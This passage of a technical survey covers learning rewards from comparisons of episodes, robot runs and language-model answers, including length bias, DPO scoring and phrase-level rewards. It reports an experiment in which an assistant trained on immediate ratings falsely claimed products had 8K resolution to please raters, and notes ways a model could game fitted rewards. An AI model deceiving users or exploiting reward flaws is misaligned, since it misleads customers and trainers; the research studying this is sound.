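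The result assumes that every episode has the same start and the same number of steps, $H$, and that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The recordings must come independently from one policy, and the true reward must be among the candidates the learner considers. The last assumption concerns *coverage*. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between how often a new policy takes some action in some state at a given step and how often the recorded policy did. With $n$ episodes and a set $\mathcal R$ of candidate rewards, the error in the new policy's estimated return is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most of order

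$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Because this definition uses single actions, $C$ can be small even when every full sequence of actions is rare in the recordings. Suppose a van chooses between two lanes 20 times, its choices never affect what comes later, and the recorded policy chose at random. Any particular sequence of lanes appears in about one recording in a million, but each lane choice at each step appears in half of them, so $C$ is 2.

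Large errors can still cancel within a total, such as +5 early in an episode and −5 later. The proof limits these errors by considering a state that many recordings pass through. If the early errors varied between recordings that reach this state, the errors in the totals would vary too, and this would show up in the fit. The early error must therefore be nearly the same however the agent got there. An error that depends only on the state reached is a potential, the same harmless rearrangement that complete episodes cannot rule out in Skalse and colleagues' analysis.

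Jia and colleagues extend the bound to comparisons of complete episodes under the logistic model. If returns range from 0 to $V$, the error bound gains a factor of $V e^{2V}$. The $e^{2V}$ term is 7.4 for $V = 1$ and about 22,000 for $V = 5$. This growth is another form of the saturation that makes long segments uninformative.

A polynomial bound can still require many episodes. The number grows with $H^3$, which is a million for 100-step episodes, although an upper bound may greatly overstate what a real task needs. The theory also assumes a fixed episode length, so it doesn't cover whether an agent should finish quickly. If the state contains the entire history, coverage of single actions is no easier to achieve than coverage of complete episodes.

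The learner may have to find informative episodes itself, which is harder. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that does this efficiently when a suitable form of coverage is possible, and extend it to comparisons. They also construct two-step tasks where the number of episodes needed to learn from totals grows exponentially with the number of reward features, although feedback on both steps makes the tasks easy. They find that fitting a reward first and then exploring with it can leave the learner collecting no useful data. Their algorithm fits rewards and values together instead.

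In practice, feedback on steps has sometimes helped. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes an experiment by Lightman and colleagues in which a model learned to check mathematical solutions. Training it on people's judgements of each reasoning step improved performance by about 8% over training it on whether the final answer was right. Jia and colleagues would attribute such a gap to the learning algorithms, not to missing information. Labelling the steps also took much more human work, because people had to read every step, whereas a computer can check a final answer.

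One can also produce step-by-step feedback from outcomes by having a policy finish the episode many times from a given step and averaging the results. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage of any policy, even a poor one, can serve as the reward for each step. When a new policy is trained on this reward, the advantages along its episodes add up, on average, to its improvement in return over the original policy, so maximising them maximises the return.

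Using the expected totals themselves as rewards can fail because it counts late rewards repeatedly. Suppose one choice gives 3 points now and nothing later, and another gives nothing now and 2 points on the next step. The expected totals are 3 and then 0 for the first choice, and 2 and then 2 for the second. An agent that adds them up gets 3 for the first and 4 for the second, so it takes the second even though the first is better.

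### Robot models that compare complete runs

Recent robot reward models learn from large numbers of complete runs, usually without new comparisons from people. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. A failed attempt is hard to score moment by moment but easy to rank below a successful run with the same instruction. The researchers generated comparisons from such pairs, from runs that followed different instructions, and from successful videos with a stretch played backwards.

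The model has one output that compares two videos and another that estimates the progress in each frame, so it doesn't have to fit the comparison labels by adding up rewards. The progress labels come from successful demonstrations and rise steadily from 0 to 1. Adding comparisons made the model better at telling successful runs from poor ones, even when all the original recordings were successful.

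Liang and colleagues reduce both videos to eight frames so that the model can't use length as a sign of quality, but this also removes most of the evidence that a faster run is better. If an engineer used the progress estimates directly as rewards in a task that ends on success, an agent would get 9 points for spending ten steps at 0.9 but only 1 for finishing immediately. Rewarding the change in progress avoids this, because an agent that stays at 0.9 gets no further reward.

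*TrustRoboReward* (2026) also combines scores for single videos with comparisons between them. When the two contradict each other, training on both would push the model in opposite directions, so the method adjusts the scores to agree with the comparisons.

A reward model can rank complete runs well and still score individual steps badly. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The strongest models' final scores ranked complete runs well enough to select good ones, but their scores during a run tracked how much of the run had passed more closely than the state of the task. RoboReward, which grades complete runs from 1 to 5, was good at filtering them but the worst at detecting when a robot lost progress. Training on reversed videos may not teach a model to detect this well, because real setbacks,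 such as dropping an object, happen while time runs forward.

A whole-run score may therefore be enough for choosing which recordings to keep. Reinforcement learning also needs accurate rewards for individual steps, because the agent will exploit any step whose reward is too high.

### Rating after the consequences

A recorded episode can end before its consequences appear. For example, a conversation with a shopping assistant ends before the customer unpacks the television. Someone who rates the conversation when it ends has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction.

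Under the bootstrapped return, the assistant can raise the rater's estimate of the future without improving the future. Learning this estimate separately from the reward doesn't help much here, because it requires recordings that end in the same state. If the state includes everything said, two different conversations never end in the same state.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) delayed the judgement. After a simulated customer made a decision, a language model simulated the outcome, and the judge, also a language model, saw this outcome when comparing conversations. The simulation didn't depend on what the assistant had claimed, so the assistant had nothing to gain from misleading the judge about the outcome.

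The researchers then recruited 200 people to test two assistants, one trained on judgements made immediately after the conversation and the other on judgements made after a simulated outcome. Each participant received a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, then questioned the assistant and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the assistant again. Buyers could then return the item.

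| Assistant's training | First rating | Second rating | True benefit | Regret rate, from returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged immediately | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Judged after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The true benefit is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on the price. The first ratings were almost equal, so on their own they would have given no reason to prefer the second assistant. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate judgements falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution, while the other correctly answered that none did.

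The participants role-played shoppers with assigned needs and saw answers generated in advance, so the size of the effect may differ for real customers. Those who bought nothing received no further information before the second rating, so they could not mark an assistant down for talking them out of a good purchase.

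## Language-model responses as segments

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. To train it on preferences, an engineer usually shows a rater two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. Each answer can count as one large step in a conversation or as a complete episode made of small steps:

| | A reply is one step | A token is one step |
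|---|---|---|
| State | the conversation so far | the prompt and the tokens written so far |
| Action | a complete reply | the next token |
| Next state | depends on what the user writes back | the same text plus one token |
| End of the episode | the conversation is over | the model writes an end-of-text token |
| Length of a rated answer | 1 | its number of tokens |

Knox and colleagues (2023) treat the conversation as the actual task. They see writing token by token as only a practical way to search for a good reply among an enormous number of possible ones.

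### A reply as one step

A single reply is a one-step segment, so if raters judge by summed reward, the labels contain no information about how much the raters care about the rest of the conversation. Standard training then treats each reply as if the conversation ended there, which amounts to setting $\gamma = 0$. Knox and colleagues observe that the developers of ChatGPT and of Sparrow, another dialogue system, did this without explaining why, although reward in a multi-step task is meant to be summed over all the steps.

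Suppose a user asks how to adjust a bicycle's brakes without saying which kind they are. The model can guess, which earns only 1 point on this turn, or ask, which earns only 3 points on the next. Asking is better whenever $\gamma$ is above 1/3. But raters who judge single replies by summed reward pick the guess 73% of the time, and a model trained with $\gamma = 0$ learns to guess.

Raters who judge decisions, and care about later turns as much as the present one, compare a total of 1 for guessing with 3 for asking a question. Guessing therefore has an optimal advantage of −2 and asking has one of 0, so the raters prefer asking 88% of the time. A model trained with $\gamma = 0$ on the resulting scores learns to ask. Ignoring later turns during training does no harm because the advantage already includes their effect. Knox and colleagues use this argument to support reading the learned score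 as an advantage. This reading requires no change to the code, and it removes both the arbitrary discount factor and the odd assumption that conversations stop after one reply.

It doesn't show that raters actually judge replies this way, which would require them to foresee how the user will respond and how well the conversation could go from there. It also doesn't help find the highest-scoring reply, and Knox and colleagues take no position on that problem.

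An engineer may also want a real reward function, so that the model can learn from the outcomes of long conversations. The regret model needs new optimal values whenever the fitted reward changes, and using it to fit a reward function for language models is still a research problem.

Keeping the existing scores and raising $\gamma$ would not work either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that comparisons between replies to the same prompt leave a separate constant undetermined for every prompt. These constants are harmless when $\gamma = 0$, but with a higher $\gamma$ the model could gain by steering users toward prompts with large constants, or by prolonging a conversation because most replies score above zero.

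### Comparing whole conversations

Researchers can show raters the rest of a conversation instead of asking them to imagine it. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Lang and colleagues (2024) argue that labels for single turns can mislead. A car dealer's very high asking price can be a sensible opening in a longer negotiation, though it may look like a mistake on its own.

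They tested this with one language model playing a teacher and another playing a student. The teacher had to discover how the student liked to learn. A larger model, Gemini Ultra, supplied the preferences. In one condition it compared whole conversations. In another it compared two possible replies at a given turn, taking into account their likely effect on the rest of the conversation.

Gemini Ultra compared pairs of teachers that had both learned from a fitted reward. It preferred the one trained on whole conversations in 55% of comparisons when the teachers had 770 million parameters, and in 82% when they had 3 billion. The researchers also trained a teacher with a variant of their own algorithm, MTPO, which doesn't assume that the choices come from an underlying reward and instead trains the model to win comparisons against its own current conversations. Gemini Ultra preferred this teacher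 to the one with a whole-conversation reward in 71% of comparisons at the smaller size and 86% at the larger.

A further condition compared how the conversation ended when continued from each of the two replies. This did no better than asking about the likely effect, although one would expect it to supply the missing foresight. A smaller judge model chose the teacher trained on whole conversations over either of the others about 60% of the time. Shani and colleagues suggest that the continuations became misleading as training changed the teacher. Raters who expect an agent to keep behaving as before face the same difficulty.

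A language model, rather than people, rated these conversations, so the results show how well each method learned that model's preferences. The methods also differed in whether training planned across turns. In a second task, where a model sold cars, the sale price provided an independent measure. Learning from comparisons of whole conversations gave an average score of 57.1, slightly below the 58.4 from training on the price itself.

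The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) lists DMPO, M-DPO and M-KTO as methods that extend direct preference optimisation (DPO) to conversations. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DMPO also adjusts for the number of turns, since conversations, like answers, differ in length.

### A fuller answer or only a longer one

If each token is a step, two answers to one prompt start in the same state, adding a token has a predictable result, and both answers run to their end. Under these conditions, summed reward and decision quality predict the same preferences, so it doesn't matter which one raters use. The answers still differ in length, which remains a difficulty.

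A standard reward model gives one score to the complete answer, and the language model receives that score at the last token. Because there is no reward per token, adding a constant to the reward changes every answer's score by the same amount, regardless of length. But if raters like long answers, the reward model can still learn to score longer answers higher.

A preference for longer answers is sometimes justified, because an answer that explains a necessary step is both longer and better than one that leaves it out. To separate the effect of length from that of quality, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, held correctness fixed. For each school mathematics problem in a set, they produced a wrong answer, a correct one of about the same length (171 words on average) and a wordy version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias should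 prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is the shorter or the wordy version.

None of the five reward models they tested did. An older model performed at chance when the answers had ordinary lengths, but usually picked the correct answer when it was the wordy one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a bias toward long answers, picked the correct answer less often when it was wordy.

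A simple correlation between score and length would not have shown this. On a general benchmark, the rank correlation was 0.61 for the older model and 0.27 for one of the newer models that penalise wordiness. Both are positive, perhaps because good answers in the benchmark tend to be longer.

Correlations between reward and length also mislead when they mix prompts. A request for an essay calls for more words than a request for a date, but a language model only chooses among answers to the prompt it is given. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction that reduced the average size of the correlation across all answers from 0.32 to 0.04. When they compared answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models tended to give higher scores to shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

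A cruder remedy is to subtract a fixed amount for each token, which is a deliberate constant shift. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with penalties of 0, 0.04 and 0.08 per token. With the largest penalty, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, and the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Expressing doubt takes words, which may explain both changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The same training without a penalty changed neither trivia accuracy nor confidence.

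Fein and colleagues instead edited the reward model. They calculated the average difference between its internal representations of wordy and concise correct answers, and removed that component before the model scored an answer. When they used the edited reward models to pick the best of 64 answers, length-adjusted quality improved for four of the five models.

Outside mathematics, it is often impossible to hold quality fixed while varying length, and preference labels can't show whether raters' shared liking for long answers is justified. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove in *BA-DPO* that this limit applies to any attribute of an answer, including length. Suppose each rater adds a personal bonus $\theta_k$ to long answers. Lowering every bonus by $c$ and adding $c$ to the true reward of long answers changes no predicted choice. The labels can therefore show only which raters like length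 more than others.

Training can amplify this shared preference for longer answers. Moving $c$ into the reward multiplies the optimal policy's odds of giving a long answer rather than its short counterpart by $e^{c/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, $c$ is 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4, so a model that originally gave the two versions equally often would give the long one 88% of the time.

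Ferrara and colleagues fit the bonuses along with the policy and, by default, keep the original model's rate of long answers. This removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused with real raters. They say that the choice of rate is a value judgement. If the longer answers were better, their default would also remove some of the improvement.

### Adding up or averaging

DPO's score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a sum over tokens,

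$$S(y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The difference between two scores predicts the rater's choice.

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token in two answers by 0.02. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer of 100 tokens scores 0.2 and one of 300 tokens scores 0.6, so DPO predicts a 60% preference for the longer one even though every token in both answers has the same score. Length-averaged methods divide the sum by the answer's length $|y|$, so both answers score the same. The developers of *Limite 1B* (2026), a small language model, used length averaging for this reason. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) also attributes DPO's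 tendency toward long, weaker answers to the sum growing with length.

The sum doesn't always favour length, however. If training has lowered every token's log-probability by 0.02, the longer answer scores −0.6 and the shorter −0.2. Measurements vary as well:

- With real raters, Ferrara and colleagues found that DPO lengthened answers both in a model with half a billion parameters and in one with 8 billion.
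- In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-4o led to answers about 200 characters longer than DPO on pairs ranked by the size of the model that wrote them. The likely cause is GPT-4o's own taste for length.
- In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), DPO shortened answers from 1,254 tokens to 921 in one model and from 580 to 533 in another, while their quality rose. SimPO, a length-averaged method, shortened them further, to 796 and 505.

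The starting model and the source of the labels therefore matter as much as the formula. Averaging also has a cost. In the corridor, the 3-step and 5-step routes to the goal both average −1 per step, so an averaged score can't represent a preference for the quicker one. And if a learner fits a separate reward $r$ for each step and averages, a constant shift cancels even between episodes of different lengths:

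$$\frac{R_1 + cT_1}{T_1} - \frac{R_2 + cT_2}{T_2} = \frac{R_1}{T_1} - \frac{R_2}{T_2}.$$

Comparing complete episodes of unequal length can reveal a constant added to every step's reward, but averaging the reward over each episode's length hides it again. In DPO, the probabilities must still sum to 1, which limits how far all the scores can move together, whereas a reward model has no such limit.

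### Answers that hit the token limit

During training, a language model's answers are limited to a maximum number of tokens, so the reward model may have to score a text that breaks off mid-sentence. If the reward model was trained only on complete answers, its score for such a text extrapolates from them. Its input doesn't include the token limit or show how the answer would have continued.

An engineer can accept this score, replace it with a fixed low one whenever the end-of-text token is missing, or subtract a fixed penalty from it. For example, a thorough answer might score 3 when complete but overrun the limit 40% of the time, in which case the cut-off text scores 2.5. A brief answer scores 2 and always fits. The model could also ramble on and hit the limit every time, again for a score of 2.5. The expected scores are:

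| Treatment of a cut-off answer | Thorough | Brief | Always overruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reward model's score | 2.8 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Replace it with −1 | 1.4 | 2 | −1 |
| Subtract 4 from it | 1.2 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Replace it with −1, when all the reward model's scores are 5 lower | −1.6 | −3 | −1 |

Without a penalty, a thorough answer is the better choice despite the overruns, but either penalty makes the brief answer best. The model therefore learns to write less, even where the longer answer was worth having.

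The last row shows a worse failure, in which the language model scores highest by never finishing its answer. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores, so a reward model whose scores are all 5 lower fits the labels equally well. The fixed score of −1 for an unfinished answer is then higher than the score of any complete one. Subtracting a penalty instead avoids this, because a shift moves every entry by the same amount. The size of the penalty still has to suit the spread of the scores.

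Whether to penalise an unfinished answer depends on whether the length limit is part of the task. If users will face the same limit, an unfinished answer is a real fault. If the limit only saves computing time, the answer has been truncated, and treating that as a failure teaches the model to be brief when nobody asked it to be.

### Phrases and sentences

A single score for a long answer gives little information about which parts were good, so some researchers fit rewards to smaller units, although the rater still compares complete answers. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an answer's length in tokens from its *feedback length*, the number of units the preference model evaluates separately. In ordinary DPO, every answer has a feedback length of 1, however long it is.

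Their method compares the two answers unit by unit and adds up the losses. For example, suppose each answer has two tokens, and the preferred answer scores 3 higher on the first token and 1 lower on the second. DPO computes a loss of 0.13 from the total difference of 2. Comparing each token separately gives a loss of 1.36, nearly all of it from the second token, so training concentrates on that token. The weakness is that tokens in the same position in the two answers may be unrelated.

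Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, split each answer into phrases and learn a reward for each phrase. They start a new phrase wherever the original model is very uncertain about the next token, because the middle of a phrase should be easier to predict than its beginning. They fit the rewards so that the average over an answer predicts the rater's choice, then train the language model to maximise the sum of the rewards.

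Fitting a reward to averages and then training on sums brings back the zero-point problem. Suppose a short answer has two phrases worth 1 each and a long answer has five worth 0.8 each. The short answer has the higher average, but its sum is 2, compared with 4 for the long answer. If every phrase were worth 1 less, the difference between the averages would be the same, but the sums would be 0 and −1. Both sets of values fit the labels equally well, but training on sums favours the long answer under the first set and the short answer under the second.

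Yin and colleagues rescale the rewards before training so that a typical phrase has a reward of about zero. They use a reference set of answers to estimate the mean and spread of phrase rewards at each relative position in an answer, then subtract the mean and divide by the spread. Without any rescaling, answers were 8% longer, and their length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by a language model, was 20% instead of 31%.

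The table shows their results for a model with 3.8 billion parameters. Arena-Hard is another benchmark that uses a language model as judge. Response lengths are in characters, measured on AlpacaEval.

| Unit that receives a reward | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.9% | 25.1% | 1,473 |
| Whole answer | 27.1% | 31.3% | 2,164 |
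| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.8% | 2,626 |
| Phrase | 31.1% | 34.0% | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.8% | 27.2% | 1,940 |
| Phrase, scored by a whole-answer reward model | 14.4% | 11.1% | 691 |

Phrase rewards gave the best quality, including in two other models. They led to answers 2% to 16% longer than whole-answer rewards did. Token rewards did worse than whole-answer rewards on Arena-Hard, so smaller units weren't better in general. Yin and colleagues think a fragment of a word means too little by itself to be given a reward.

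In the last row, answers shrank to less than half the starting length. Yin and colleagues take this as evidence that phrase rewards require a reward model trained on phrases. Negative scores for most phrases could also explain the shorter answers, because the language model would then lose points by continuing to write.

Raters can also compare the small units directly. Assmus and colleagues tried this with SP3O, their method, which uses no reward model, to make the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J less toxic. At each training step, GPT-J wrote two continuations for each of eight prompts. Online DPO and P3O compared the two continuations of each prompt. SP3O instead split all 16 continuations into sentences and paired the sentences at random, so a pair could come from different prompts or from the same continuation. An automatic toxicity detector supplied the labels.

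With continuations of up to 64 tokens, SP3O reached lower toxicity than Online DPO for the same amount of change to the model, and did about as well as P3O. As the researchers raised the limit to 128 and 256 tokens, SP3O needed fewer steps to reduce toxicity and the other two methods needed more. The trade-off between toxicity and change to the model stayed much the same.

Longer continuations gave SP3O more labels. If sentences average 20 tokens, 16 continuations yield about 32 pairs at 64 tokens each and about 104 at 256, while the other methods get eight pairs at either length. The software counts a sentence cut off by the token limit as a segment, and the longer limit also reduced the share of these. With the same average sentence length, they would be one segment in four at 64 tokens and one in 13 at 256.

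Toxicity is easy to judge from short segments, because a reader can usually recognise an insult without seeing what follows. The same isn't true of an argument or a proof, where a sentence may be good only because of what comes next. The experiment also doesn't show how sentence comparisons affect the length of a model's output. Assmus and colleagues averaged log-probabilities over each segment to avoid problems with varying lengths, and evaluated every model on 64-token continuations.
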